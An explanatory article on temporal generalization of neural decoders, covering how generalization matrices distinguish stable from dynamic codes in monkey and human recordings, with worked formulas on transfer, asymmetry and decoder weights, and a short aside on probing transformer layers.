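# Temporal generalization of decoders as a test of stable and dynamic neural codes

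## Population activity, decoders and the question of a lasting code

Temporal generalization tests whether brain activity carries information in the same form over time. A researcher trains a decoder on recordings from one moment after a stimulus, then tests it on recordings from every other moment. A decoder is a classifier that predicts some variable, such as "cat or dog", from the activity of many neurons or sensors. If the decoder still works a second later, the activity carries the information in much the same form as before. If it fails but a new decoder trained on the later moment succeeds, the information is still there in a different form. Neuroscientists mostly use the method to study perception and short-term memory. Researchers use a similar method on language models, training a classifier at one word or layer and testing it at others.

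King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, systematized the method of training a decoder at every time point, testing each one at every time point, and arranging the scores in a grid called the generalization matrix. Their article cites earlier uses of the basic idea in work on recordings from animals' neurons by Meyers and colleagues (2008), Nikolić and colleagues (2009), Zhang and colleagues (2011) and Stokes and colleagues (2013), and in a few studies with human volunteers. Because these uses were sporadic, King and Dehaene argued for making the full grid a general tool, and they simulated how different kinds of brain activity would appear in it.

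### Activity as a point, a decoder as a weighted sum

Carlson, Grootswagers and Robinson (2019), in *An introduction to time-resolved decoding analysis for M/EEG*, explain decoding with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer wears a cap with 64 electrodes and looks at an X on 40 trials and an O on another 40. Two electrodes at the back of the head, read 100 milliseconds after the picture appears, give a pair of voltages for each trial. Each trial can then be plotted as a dot on a graph with one axis per electrode. If the X dots tend to lie in a different part of the graph from the O dots, a straight line can more or less separate them.

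With all 64 electrodes, the sheet becomes a space with 64 axes. Nobody can picture that, but the arithmetic is the same. It also works for 200 neurons, with a firing rate on each axis instead of a voltage. In this way, neuroscientists treat population activity as a point that moves over time in a space with one axis per neuron or sensor.

A linear decoder multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results:

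s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the readings from the n neurons or sensors, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The decoder outputs "X" if the score s exceeds a threshold and "O" otherwise. Training finds weights and a threshold that separate the two classes well. It uses the pattern difference, the vector from the mean activity for one class to the mean activity for the other.

A decoder's weights are not a reliable map of where the information is. Carlson and colleagues describe a sensor that picks up only electrical noise from the room. It holds no information about X and O, yet a good decoder may give it a substantial weight, because subtracting its reading removes the same noise from a sensor that does hold information. Two decoders from different moments can therefore have different weights even though the pattern difference has not changed. Testing one decoder on the other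 moment's data is a more direct check than comparing weights.

The decoder must also be tested on trials it was not trained on. If the experimenter trains on 60 of the 80 trials, a flat boundary can almost always separate those 60 points in a 64-dimensional space, however they are labelled, even at random. A perfect score on the training trials would therefore be no evidence that the activity differs between the classes. The usual remedy is to hold some trials out. In the X-and-O experiment, the researcher splits the data into four blocks, trains on three, tests on the fourth, repeats this until each block has served as the test, and averages the four accuracies. With two equally common classes, chance is 50%.

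More flexible classifiers exist, with curved boundaries, but in practice they rarely do better on brain recordings, and there is a reason of principle for leaving them alone. The main visual area at the back of the brain already contains, in tangled form, everything needed to recognise a face. With a powerful enough classifier, as King and Dehaene point out, a researcher could extract even abstract information from it, and would learn little about what the area makes available to the rest of the brain. A weighted sum is closer to what a single neuron could compute from its inputs. (That argument is weaker for electrodes on the scalp, since no neuron receives input from the whole surface of the brain.)

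### Two codes with the same accuracy curve

Repeating the procedure at every time point gives a curve of accuracy against time. If the curve stays high for two seconds, the information was available throughout, but the activity carrying it may have changed.

A made-up example shows why. An animal has to remember whether it saw a cat or a dog while an experimenter records two neurons, A and B. The table gives their average firing rates, in spikes per second, under two possible arrangements.

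| Arrangement | Neuron | First second: cat / dog | Second second: cat / dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron fires throughout | A | 10 / 2 | 10 / 2 |
| | B | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Two neurons fire in turn | A | 10 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| | B | 2 / 2 | 10 / 2 |

If both neurons are equally noisy, a decoder trained separately at each moment performs equally well in both arrangements, because there is always one neuron whose firing rate differs by 8 spikes per second between cat and dog. The two accuracy curves are therefore flat and identical.

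Suppose the decoder trained on the first second, which puts its weight on A and its threshold at 6, is tested on the next second. If A fires throughout, the decoder works as well as before. If the neurons fire in turn, A is down at 2 whatever the animal saw, so the decoder outputs "dog" on nearly every trial and is right about half the time, which is chance. King and Dehaene likewise found in simulations that a source that stayed active, a chain of different sources, and a source that switched off and came back all gave the same accuracy curve, but their grids were easy to tell apart.

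In the first arrangement, a stable code, the pattern difference keeps its direction (along A's axis), so one decoder works throughout. In the second, a dynamic code, the information stays decodable while the pattern carrying it changes.

Whether the brain uses a stable or a dynamic code matters mostly because downstream areas have to read the information. The connections from one brain area to the next act roughly like the decoder's weights, and if those connections are fixed, a stable code can be read at any moment with no further machinery. A dynamic code seems much harder to read. As Curtis and Sprague (2021) explain in *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, a downstream area would have to keep track of how each neuron's meaning changes over the trial. Its weights would have to change too, or it would need some signal of how much time had passed.

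This worry is real but easy to overstate, as the toy example shows. A downstream neuron that added the firing of A and B would receive 12 spikes per second for a cat and 4 for a dog in both seconds. It could read the memory with fixed weights throughout, though the idle neuron would add some noise. So a decoder trained at one moment can fail at another even when a different fixed reader would work at both. The idea of a stable subspace, a few fixed directions along which information stays readable while the rest of the activity changes, builds on this. But if A fired more for cats in the first second and more for dogs in the second, and B were uninformative, no fixed set of weights could work at both times.

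The brain does not necessarily rely mainly on the steady part of a signal. Stokes (2015), in *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*, describes work on locusts in which an odour sets off a series of changing patterns in one group of neurons before the group settles into a steady state. The neurons that receive its output respond most strongly while the patterns are changing and are relatively quiet once the group reaches the steady state.

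### The delayed-response task and persistent firing

Much of the argument over stable and dynamic codes grew out of one kind of experiment, the delayed-response task. In the classic version, a monkey sees where the experimenter puts some food. An opaque screen then hides the food for several seconds, the delay period, after which the monkey chooses a location. The hiding place varies at random from trial to trial, so the monkey must remember the latest one to do well. Wang (2005), in *Discovering spatial working memory fields in prefrontal cortex*, traces the task to W. S. Hunter in the 1910s. In the 1930s, C. F. Jacobsen showed that monkeys with damage to the frontal part of the brain did badly at it. In 1971, two groups, Kubota and Niki in Japan and Fuster and Alexander in the United States, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that kept firing at a raised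 rate through the delay.

The earlier experiments didn't control where the monkeys looked. A monkey could stare at the right spot throughout the delay instead of remembering it, so the neurons might only have been reflecting the direction of its gaze. Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic addressed this in 1989 by using eye movements as the response. In their task, the monkey fixes its gaze on the centre of a screen while a target flashes off to one side for half a second. It must keep looking at the centre for a further 3 to 5 seconds before it may look to where the target was.

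*Cellular Basis of Working Memory* (Goldman-Rakic, 1995) shows one neuron from these experiments. On trial after trial, its firing rose when a target at the bottom of the screen disappeared, stayed high for the whole delay, and stopped as the eyes began to move. When the monkey had to remember a target at the top, the neuron fired less than its resting rate. Other neurons preferred other locations. When the monkey looked to the wrong place, the delay firing was disrupted, which suggests that the behaviour depended on it.

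Findings like these led to the view that short-term memory rests on persistent firing. Goldman-Rakic proposed a circuit in which neurons that prefer the same location excite one another, so their activity can sustain itself after the target has gone, and inhibit neurons that prefer the opposite location. The simplest version of this view predicts a stable code. If the same neurons keep firing for the same location, a decoder trained early in the delay should also work late in the delay. The prediction covers only the delay. Even in the classic recordings, some neurons fired only for the flash and others only for the eye movement, so nobody expected one pattern to last the whole trial.

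Stokes reviews the evidence that led people to doubt this picture. When the delay always has the same length, strong firing sometimes appears only towards its end. In one experiment, monkeys also had to attend to a particular location until partway through the delay. During this extra task, firing specific to the remembered location nearly disappeared, even on trials the monkeys got right, and it returned afterwards. Stokes suggests that memories may partly be stored in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, which recordings of firing don't measure directly.

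Researchers still disagree about whether firing stays raised throughout the memory delay. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded hundreds of prefrontal neurons at once in three monkeys and analysed single trials. The remembered location could be decoded in bursts averaging about 190 milliseconds, separated by lapses of about 150 milliseconds when firing fell to its resting level. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, made similar recordings in two monkeys and also found that the decodable information came and went. But they found no more silences across groups of similarly tuned neurons than chance would produce, and the pooled firing at a recording site stayed above its resting level through the delay, at least when the monkey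 was remembering a location that those neurons favoured.

Neither result shows whether the code is stable, because both groups trained a new decoder at each time point in the delay to track the remembered location. These decoders would do equally well whether one neuron fired throughout the delay or several fired in turn. The population as a whole could fire persistently in either case.

### What the recordings resolve

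The experiments in this field use four kinds of recording, and a "pattern" means something different in each.

- Single-neuron recording uses fine electrodes in the brain to pick up the individual spikes of nearby cells, to the millisecond, though only at the few places where the electrodes sit.
- Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, also millisecond by millisecond, but each electrode mixes the activity of thousands of neurons.
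- Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields outside the head that the same kind of activity produces, with equally fine timing and a similar mixing of sources.
- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, typically 2 to 3 millimetres across, and its signal lags over seconds, too slowly to follow most of the changes at issue here.

The pattern across MEG sensors could therefore stay stable while the set of active neurons producing it changes considerably. King and Dehaene list as an open question whether the dynamics of single neurons correspond in any regular way to those of the signals measured outside the head.

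Until recently, laboratories recorded one or a few neurons at a time and then combined trials from different days into a "pseudo-population", as though the cells had all been active together. This removes any fluctuations the neurons share. Mozumder and colleagues tested how much this matters for decoding. Neurons recorded together gave significantly lower accuracy than a pseudo-population of the same cells in 7 of 13 sessions, higher accuracy in one, and no clear difference in five. The accuracies were still close, so those in older studies of this kind are probably only slightly too high.

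### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Language models offer a cleaner case, since a researcher can read out every internal number exactly. The standard type of model, a transformer, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns the token at each position into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and usually credit the framing to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, examines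 a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A text of 100 tokens gives it 3,200 vectors, counting one per position after each layer, all in the same 4,096-dimensional space. A classifier trained on vectors from one layer and position, called a probe, can therefore run on vectors from any other without modification. Moving a probe along the text is only loosely like moving a decoder through time, because each position has its own residual stream, and a later position holds information about an earlier word only if attention has copied it across.

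## How the generalization matrix is built and what its patterns mean

If an experimenter samples brain activity every 10 milliseconds for one second, the generalization matrix has 100 training times and 100 testing times, or 10,000 scores. King and Dehaene put training time on the vertical axis and testing time on the horizontal axis. Each row shows how one decoder performs over the whole second. The diagonal, where training and testing times are the same, is the usual curve of decoding performance over time.

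### From trials to a grid of scores

For two classes, the procedure goes like this:

1. Line up all trials on the moment the stimulus appeared, and set a quarter of them aside.
2. Train a decoder on the other trials, using only their readings at one time t.
3. Run this decoder on the trials set aside, first with their readings at t and then with their readings at every other time.
4. Compute a score for each testing time. These scores fill one row of the grid.
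5. Do the same for every other training time, then repeat everything with each of the other quarters set aside, and average the four grids.

Researchers test each decoder on the same held-out trials at every testing time. Held-out trials are needed even when the training and testing times differ, because brain signals change slowly and a trial's signal at 310 milliseconds resembles its signal at 300, noise included. If trial 7 were used for both training and testing, a decoder that had fitted its noise at 300 milliseconds would have inflated accuracy on it at 310. The inflation would be larger still on the diagonal, where the training and testing times match, so the matrix would show a ridge there even if the code were perfectly stable.

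Some researchers build the grid without a classifier. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) randomly split the trials for each of eight remembered locations into two halves. In each half, they compute the difference between the activity patterns for each of the 28 pairs of locations. They then correlate, across neurons, a pair's difference in one half at one time with its difference in the other half at another time. The correlation is near zero if no consistent pattern separates the two locations.

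### AUC and accuracy

King and Dehaene recommend filling the cells with the AUC, the probability that a decoder scores a random trial of one class above a random trial of the other. If the classes are cats and dogs, the AUC is the share of all cat-dog trial pairs in which the cat trial has the higher score. It requires no threshold, which matters when a decoder is tested at a time other than the one it was trained on.

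Suppose a decoder's scores average +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold at 0. It is right on 84% of trials, and its AUC is 0.92. Half a second later, the animal being recorded is more alert and every score is 5 higher. Cats now average 6 and dogs 4, so the decoder outputs "cat" on practically every trial and its accuracy falls to 50%. The AUC is still 0.92, because the two sets of scores are as far apart as before.

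The AUC is therefore a better guide than accuracy to whether the pattern difference has kept its direction. However, a shift in the decoder's output that lowers accuracy would also affect a downstream neuron with fixed input weights and a fixed firing threshold, unless something compensated for it. A high AUC away from the diagonal is evidence that fixed weights would be enough to separate the conditions, but it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would also work.

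### Tests against chance and against the diagonal

Testing 10,000 cells at a 5% error rate would flag about 500 by chance. The cluster-based permutation test relies on the fact that neighbouring cells come from nearly the same data, so a real effect tends to cover a patch of the grid. Spaak and colleagues shuffle the labels of the remembered locations 1,000 times and recompute the grid each time to see what scores arise by chance. A cell in the real grid becomes a candidate if its score is higher than 95% of the shuffled scores. Adjacent candidates form a cluster, and the researchers add up its scores. They call the largest cluster significant if its sum is higher than the largest sum in 95% of the shuffled grids. The test provides little evidence about any single cell at a cluster's edge, so the exact millisecond at which a patch begins is unreliable.

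An above-chance score away from the diagonal doesn't make a code stable. To show that a code is dynamic, researchers have to show that the score drops relative to both corresponding diagonal cells. Suppose a decoder trained at 200 milliseconds scores poorly at 600. There may be little information left at 600 milliseconds, in which case a decoder trained there would also do poorly, or there may have been little at 200 to learn from. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates* therefore counts a cell as evidence for a dynamic code only if its score is significantly below both of its diagonal cells, here 200/200 and 600/600. Spaak and colleagues apply the same rule with permutation tests and compute the share of cells that satisfy it at each time point, which they call the dynamicism index.

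### The score of a transferred decoder

How far the score should drop is a matter of geometry, and for linear discriminant analysis, one of the standard linear decoders, the calculation is short. Assume that the trials of each class scatter around their mean in a bell-shaped cloud, and that the cloud has the same shape for both classes. Write d(t) for the pattern difference at time t. Write Σ(t) for the noise covariance, a table that lists how much each sensor fluctuates between trials of the same class and how far each pair of sensors fluctuates together. Linear discriminant analysis uses the weights

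w(t) = Σ(t)⁻¹ d(t)

which separate the classes at time t better than any other weights could. Apply them to data from another time t′. The mean scores of the two classes then differ by w(t)·d(t′), and within each class the scores have variance w(t)ᵀ Σ(t′) w(t). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives

separation = w(t)·d(t′) / √( w(t)ᵀ Σ(t′) w(t) )

To get from there to the AUC, draw one trial from each class and subtract one score from the other. The result has twice the variance of a single score, so the probability that the two trials are in the right order is

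AUC = Φ( separation / √2 )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If every sensor has independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, the weights simply point along d(t), and the separation becomes

separation = |d(t′)| cos θ / σ

Here θ is the angle between the pattern differences at the training and testing times, and |d(t′)| is the length of the difference at the testing time. The length of the difference at the training time no longer appears in the expression.

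The table shows this for two sensors with σ = 1 and a decoder trained on the pattern difference (2, 0). The last column gives the score of a decoder trained at the testing time.

| Pattern difference at testing time | Angle | Separation | AUC of transferred decoder | AUC of the time's own decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0° | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (0, 2) | 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| (−2, 0) | 180° | −2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
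| (1.2, 1.6) | 53° | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| (2.4, 3.2) | 53° | 2.4 | 0.955 | 0.998 |

The first three rows are the textbook cases of a stable code, a completely changed code and a reversed code. The other two are harder to interpret in a grid. When the pattern has rotated by 53 degrees, the AUC is still 0.80, which many researchers would report as successful generalization. If the signal has also doubled in strength, the AUC rises to 0.955, above the 0.92 the decoder gets at its own training time. A smaller rotation of 20 degrees barely lowers the AUC, from 0.92 to 0.91.

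Good transfer therefore shows that the later pattern difference has a sizeable component along the earlier one, but not that the code is unchanged. The same problem arises when researchers test decoders across conditions instead of times. In *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests of invariant and configural neural representation*, researchers trained a decoder on fMRI signals from the primary visual cortex to read the position of a stimulus at one orientation, then tested it at other orientations. Many researchers take above-chance transfer in such a test as evidence that the code for one property doesn't depend on the other. The study's researchers had predicted from theory that the test would yield false positives, and found that it did.

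The last row also shows why it is worth checking both halves of the grid. Training early and testing late gives an AUC of 0.955, which is above one of the two corresponding diagonal values (0.92 and 0.998), so the rule of Spaak and colleagues does not flag that cell. Training late and testing early gives 0.80, which is below both, so the rule would flag that cell with enough trials.

### The seven simulated dynamics

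King and Dehaene simulated seven kinds of activity and computed the grid for each.

| Dynamics | Simulated activity | Resulting grid |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three regions respond at three separate times | Three separate patches on the diagonal |
| Sustained | One source stays active | A filled square |
| Chain | Different sources take over from one another | A band along the diagonal |
| Reactivated | One source falls silent and later returns | Two patches on the diagonal, and two more where one period meets the other |
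| Oscillating | One source keeps reversing its sign | Patches below chance among those above it |
| Ramping | One source slowly gains strength | A square with slightly different scores on the two sides of the diagonal |
| Jittered | The source starts at a different time on each trial | A patch blurred in both directions |

Most of these patterns follow from the angle θ. In the sustained case, θ is zero throughout. In the chain, θ is close to 90 degrees for any two moments that don't share an active source, so the width of the band reflects how long each source stays active. When a source reactivates, θ returns to zero and the decoder trained during its earlier activation works again.

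Real grids are rarely this clean. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on decoding, notes that scores normally fall systematically with distance from the diagonal. A grid can also show a square and a ridge at once. Suppose half of the squared length of the pattern difference comes from neurons that keep their preference, and the other half from a group that is replaced again and again. Any two distant moments then have pattern differences 60 degrees apart. With the lengths and noise from the table above, the score is 0.92 on the diagonal and 0.76 in the rest of the square. It would be partly right to call this code dynamic because of the ridge, or stable because of the square.

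Blurring pushes the grid towards stability. If a chain of sources runs a little faster on some trials than on others, a decoder trained at one moment learns a mixture of neighbouring stages and works over a longer stretch than any single stage lasts. (Filtering and the mixing of sources at the sensors can have similar effects in human recordings.)

For the oscillating case, King and Dehaene cite an experiment by Fuentemilla and colleagues (2010), who trained a classifier while volunteers looked at indoor or outdoor scenes and tested it while they held the scenes in memory. Performance was above chance and fluctuated 4 to 8 times a second. In the formula, a fluctuation that stays above chance suggests that the length of the pattern difference rises and falls while its direction stays roughly the same. The score drops below 0.5 only if cos θ becomes negative. Several groups have reported such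 dips away from the diagonal, and King and Dehaene left the cause of these dips open.

Decoders can be trained on one condition and tested on another. If the brain goes through the same stages faster in the second condition, the band moves off the diagonal, and if one stage drops out, the band has a gap. King and Dehaene cite recordings from rats to show that such changes of speed occur. Hippocampal neurons that fire in sequence as a rat runs along a track repeat the sequence about 20 times faster during slow-wave sleep. If decoders were trained on running and tested on sleep, the repeated sequence would appear on the usual axes as a band about 20 times as steep as the diagonal.

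### Why the two halves of the grid can differ

For the ramping case, King and Dehaene report that a decoder trained on strong signals and tested on weak ones does better than one trained on weak signals and tested on strong ones. They expect the same asymmetry between two conditions that differ in signal strength. *Beyond core object recognition* used this to interpret recordings of people looking at whole and partly hidden objects. If hiding part of an object merely weakened the signal, decoders should transfer better from whole to partly hidden objects than the other way round. The study found no such asymmetry but did find that the band was shifted, and therefore concluded that the brain takes longer to process partly hidden objects.

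The formula gives the opposite order. With equal independent noise, the separation is |d(t′)| cos θ / σ when the decoder is trained at t and tested at t′, and |d(t)| cos θ / σ when the times are swapped. The angle is the same both ways, so the test with the stronger signal gets the higher score. But this assumes that the decoder's weights are exact. The natural argument for King and Dehaene's claim is that they aren't, and that cleaner training data give better weights.

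That argument can be checked. Keep the direction of the pattern difference fixed, and let the researcher estimate it from n trials per class and p sensors. Each sensor's entry in the estimate is a difference between two averages over n trials, so its error has variance 2σ²/n. Over all sensors the squared length of the error is about 2pσ²/n. When there are many sensors, nearly all of this error lies at right angles to the true pattern. Let a = |d|/σ be the signal-to-noise ratio in the training data, and let c = 2p/n. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is then about a/√(a² + c). For two times with signal-to-noise ratios a and b, this gives

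train at a, test at b: separation ≈ ab / √(a² + c)

train at b, test at a: separation ≈ ab / √(b² + c)

The numerators are equal, and if a is the weaker signal, the first denominator is smaller. Training on weak data and testing on strong data therefore works better than the reverse for every value of c. Strong training data improve the weights, but never by enough to offset the weaker signal in the test data.

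With 64 sensors and 32 trials per class, c is 4. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratios are 1 and 3. The diagonal cells then have AUCs of 0.62 and 0.96. Training on the weak signal and testing on the strong one gives an AUC of about 0.83, and the reverse gives 0.72. Both transferred scores lie between the diagonal scores, and the algebra shows that this always holds when only the signal strength changes. A change in strength alone therefore cannot bring a cell below both of its diagonal cells, which is a good argument for the stricter rule.

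Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, reached the same conclusion about the rule. They added different amounts of noise to simulated and real fMRI responses, then trained decoders at each noise level and tested them at all the others. No cell in the resulting matrix satisfied the rule for a dynamic code.

*Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) reports simulations in which the two directions were ordered as the formula predicts. The simulated brain region had 30 by 30 voxels, the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures. Of these, 392 responded to two conditions, half more strongly to one and half to the other. Two datasets shared exactly this pattern and differed only in the noise, with 16 trials per condition in each. When the noise was equal,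 the direction of transfer made no difference. When one dataset was much noisier, accuracy was higher after training on the noisy one and testing on the clean one, by more than 10 percentage points when their respective signal-to-noise ratios were about 0.05 and above 0.4. (The paper defines the ratio differently from a and b above, so the numbers aren't comparable.) The results were the same for linear discriminant analysis and support vector machines, another common kind of linear classifier.

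They ran the simulation because researchers had drawn much stronger conclusions from such asymmetries. Eger and colleagues (2009) trained a decoder to use brain activity to tell numbers apart. It generalized from written digits to groups of dots, but not from dots to digits. Eger and colleagues took this to support a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to the number of dots also learn to respond to digits. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck confirmed that such a subset can produce an asymmetry. With equal noise, training on the smaller set of informative voxels and testing on the larger set worked better than the reverse. But a difference in signal-to-noise ratio alone also produces an asymmetry, so the asymmetry isn't evidence for a subset unless the researcher can show that noise levels are similar.

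In the simple model, asymmetry alone cannot show that one dataset uses a subset of the other's informative voxels. If only k of K equally informative voxels carry the information in one dataset, cos θ is √(k/K) in both directions, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the shorter pattern difference in that dataset. A uniformly weaker response in all K voxels could produce an asymmetry of the same size. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher would have to check how far both transferred scores fall below the diagonal.

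*Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* tested a theory that every processing stage present when a person fails to see a stimulus also occurs when the person sees it, and that seeing adds further stages. The theory predicts that decoders will transfer better from unseen to seen trials than from seen to unseen trials. A stronger signal on seen trials would also be expected to produce this difference.

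So who is right about the order? King and Dehaene offer no derivation, and the simulations disagree. Degutis and colleagues report that accuracy in theirs depended more on the training data than on the test data, which favours King and Dehaene's order. They were decoding a continuous quantity, the orientation of a grating, with a regression method, so the two-class formula does not carry over directly. The derivation above rests on several assumptions, and dropping any of three can reverse the result:

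- Both datasets have the same number of trials. If the weak condition has 8 trials per class and the strong one 64, the AUC in the example is about 0.70 from weak to strong and 0.74 from strong to weak. Two times from the same trials always have equal numbers, but two conditions often don't.
- The noise changes only in amount. If its correlations across sensors change too, either direction can win, even with exact weights.
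- The quality of the weights improves less than proportionally with the signal. This holds for the simple decoder above, but may fail for a method that first discards the sensors it rates as uninformative, since with a weak signal it could discard the useful ones.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck advise researchers to report both directions and to base the conclusion about similarity on the better one. That is sensible for testing whether two patterns have anything in common. However, a researcher who picks the better direction after seeing the results must correct for having tested both, and a single good score does not rule out a 53-degree rotation between the patterns.

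### Different dynamics with the same matrix

In the simple model, the scores in a noise-free grid determine the length of every pattern difference and the angle between any two of them. Even these scores don't show which neurons produce the pattern, or how many. One neuron with a difference of 2 between cat and dog gives the same grid as four neurons with a difference of 1 each, because (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length.

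Desbordes and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes*, used simulations to show that quite different dynamics can produce indistinguishable matrices. They compared sparse with distributed activity, as in the example just given. They also compared active units responding more strongly with new units joining them. Judging by the formula, one possible reason the second pair looks alike is that the scores reach a ceiling. Suppose the pattern difference starts as (1, 1, 0, 0), with σ = 0.25. If the two active neurons increase their response by about 40%, the pattern keeps its direction. If the other two neurons join in instead, it becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), a rotation of 45 degrees. The signal is so strong that every cell of both matrices rounds to an AUC of 1.00.

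To tell such cases apart, Desbordes and colleagues add two measures computed from the decoder's weights. The rotation angle comes from the cosine similarity between the weights at two times:

cos θ = w(t)·w(t′) / ( |w(t)| |w(t′)| )

The angle would be 0 degrees for the two neurons that respond more strongly and 45 degrees when the other two join them. Feature density describes whether many units contribute to the decoder or only a few. One standard measure of this kind of difference is the participation ratio, (Σwᵢ²)² / Σwᵢ⁴, which is 1 for the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

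In *Unraveling the geometry of neural representational dynamics in rapid visual processing*, Chen, Isik and Bonner (2025) used EEG recordings from people who saw pictures of objects in quick succession. They trained decoders for object features at each time point and tracked the decoders' weights over time. The weights for a given feature rotated until they were orthogonal to the earlier ones, and the rotation was consistent across trials.

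The consistency matters because estimation error alone can make weights appear to rotate. In the example with 64 sensors, 32 trials per class and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, two decoders trained on separate sets of trials from the same time point would have weights about 78 degrees apart. An angle between weights from different time points therefore means little without a baseline. Degutis and colleagues compare planes in activity space instead of single weight vectors. They split their data in half, measure the angle between the two halves' planes at the same time point, and subtract it from the angle between time points.

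More trials don't fix the other problem, which is that the weights depend on the noise covariance. Carlson and colleagues illustrated this with a sensor that picks up only noise. In a two-sensor example where the second sensor is of this kind, the pattern difference could be (2, 0). When the sensors' noise is independent, the best weights are proportional to (1, 0). If the noise correlation later rises to 0.8, the best weights become proportional to (1, −0.8), a rotation of 39 degrees, even though the pattern difference hasn't changed.

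This also affects the generalization matrix. In the same example, if the noise in each sensor has a standard deviation of 1, the early decoder has an AUC of 0.92 at its own time and the late decoder has an AUC of 0.99 at its own time. The late decoder has an AUC of only 0.87 on early data, because it subtracts a sensor whose noise doesn't match there. That is below both diagonal cells, so it would count as evidence for a dynamic code under the strict rule.

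Haufe and colleagues described a way to correct the weights in 2014. Multiplying the weights of linear discriminant analysis by the noise covariance recovers the pattern difference, since Σ(t) Σ(t)⁻¹ d(t) = d(t). *Perceptual similarity of visual patterns predicts the similarity of their dynamic neural activation patterns measured with MEG* (2015) multiplied its weights by the covariance of the data in this way before mapping them onto the sensors. Measuring the rotation angle between the recovered patterns, or correlating pattern differences directly as Spaak and colleagues do, avoids mistaking a change in noise correlations for a change in code.

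The choice of sensors also affects the added measures. If a recording device mixes its input channels in a fixed, invertible way, linear discriminant analysis with exact weights gives the same generalization matrix before and after the mixing, but the rotation angle and feature density generally change. In EEG, a density computed from the weights describes how many electrodes the decoder uses and is weak evidence of how many neurons carry the information.

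## A category code that moves through successive patterns in the monkey brain

*Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex* (Meyers, Freedman and colleagues, 2008) contains one of the earliest generalization matrices built from the firing of single neurons. It used recordings that Freedman and colleagues had published in 2003. Two macaques looked at a picture for 600 milliseconds, waited through a one-second delay, and then saw a second picture. The monkey had to release a lever if both pictures showed cats or both showed dogs, and keep holding it otherwise. The monkeys got about 90% of trials right.

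Freedman and colleagues morphed three cats into three dogs in steps of 20%, which gave 42 possible first pictures. A picture that was 60% cat counted as a cat, even though it closely resembled the 60% dog blend of the same two animals. The researchers recorded 443 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and 525 in the prefrontal cortex.

Meyers and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes in 150-millisecond windows, moved in 50-millisecond steps. For each window, they averaged the training trials of each category into a template, then assigned each test trial to the template it correlated with more strongly. Correlation doesn't change when all the readings increase by the same amount or are multiplied by the same factor, so a general rise in activity of either kind can't make the decoder fail when it is tested at a different time from training.

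The table gives its accuracy for the category of the first picture, using 256 neurons from each area. Chance is 50%.

| Time | Inferior temporal | Prefrontal |
|---|---|---|
| 225 ms after the first picture appears | 92.0% | 81.3% |
| 425 ms after the first picture appears | 82.1% | 82.0% |
| 525 ms into the delay | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| 225 ms after the second picture appears | 77.9% | 88.4% |

The early lead of the inferior temporal cortex came largely from visual features, since a decoder can separate cats from dogs by any feature the cats share. To reduce the influence of such features, Meyers and colleagues trained the decoder on pictures derived from two of the cats and two of the dogs, and tested it on those derived from the third of each. On this measure, which they call abstract category information, the two areas started about equal and the prefrontal cortex led from the delay onwards.

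In the matrix for abstract category information, the best decoder for every testing time was the one trained at that time. In the prefrontal cortex, decoders transferred poorly between any two periods of the trial, leaving the diagonal band that a chain of successive patterns produces. In the inferior temporal cortex, decoders did transfer between the first picture and the second, but this may have been only because the two looked alike, since both came from the same six animals.

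In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the signal was weak during the delay and strong after the second picture appeared, yet decoders trained during the delay were the best at reading delay activity. This is evidence against a stable code. Meyers and colleagues reasoned that if the pattern kept its direction, the best decoder for any moment would be one trained when the signal was strongest, because it would have the least noisy weights. The formulas for a change in strength alone support this reasoning, since they show that a decoder trained on a strong signal reads weak data better than one trained on the weak data.

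The article plots the off-diagonal scores as a coloured grid and as curves for three training times but doesn't list the numbers, so readers can only estimate the size of the drop. The drop during the delay can't have been large, because accuracy started at about 67% and even a complete failure to transfer would lower it by only 17 percentage points, to chance.

### Removing the most informative neurons

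A decoder trained at one time can also fail at another because the same neurons carry the information throughout but adapt by different amounts. To check this, Meyers and colleagues ranked the neurons in each time window by how clearly their firing separated cats from dogs on the training trials. At almost every time, decoding from the top 16 neurons was almost as accurate as decoding from all of them. After the second picture appeared, the top eight prefrontal neurons gave 78.2% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for all 256.

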